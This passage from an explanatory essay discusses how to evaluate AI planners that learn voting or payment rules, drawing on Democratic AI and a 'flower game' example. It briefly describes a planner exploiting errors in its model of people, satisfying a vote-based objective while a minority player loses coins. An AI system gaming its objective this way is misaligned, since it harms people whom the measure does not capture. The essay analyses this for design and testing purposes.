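A designer can train several planners with different objectives, rather than settle on one score, and show people what each would pay to whom. This takes more computing time, and someone still has to choose among the planners. The comparison should also use the results of the finished rules, because Ding and colleagues found that changing the weights in an objective can have little effect on what training produces.

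Explaining the rules before a vote could correct mistakes about payoffs. That would make the vote a better measure of what players want, but it would not protect player 1. If players 2, 3 and 4 had voted for B because they misjudged their own payoffs, a clear explanation would lead them to choose C.

The evidence that explanation has an effect is indirect, because the better-rated rule in the flower game differed from its rival in more than its description. No published experiment appears to compare the paid votes of voters who received an explanation of a learned rule with those of voters who did not.

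Complicated rules also need simplifying first, as in the flower game. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that there may be a basic trade-off between how powerful a learned system is and how well people can understand it.

### Testing on new people

Testing a planner with people who took no part in its training can reveal whether it has exploited errors in its model of people. In Democratic AI, for example, such tests showed how far off some of the margins predicted with virtual players were. These tests require recruiting more participants and risk exposing them to a bad rule.

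Ordinary participants may also miss weaknesses that someone looking for them would find. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to train a participant that seriously disrupts a learned mechanism. Designers could therefore pay some testers for exploiting the mechanism, rather than only for playing under it.

A new test cannot reveal a flaw in the objective if it uses the same measure as the training. New players would still prefer C to B by three votes to one, so a designer looking only at votes would conclude that the planner had succeeded. The test would also have to record what happened to the player who lost five coins.
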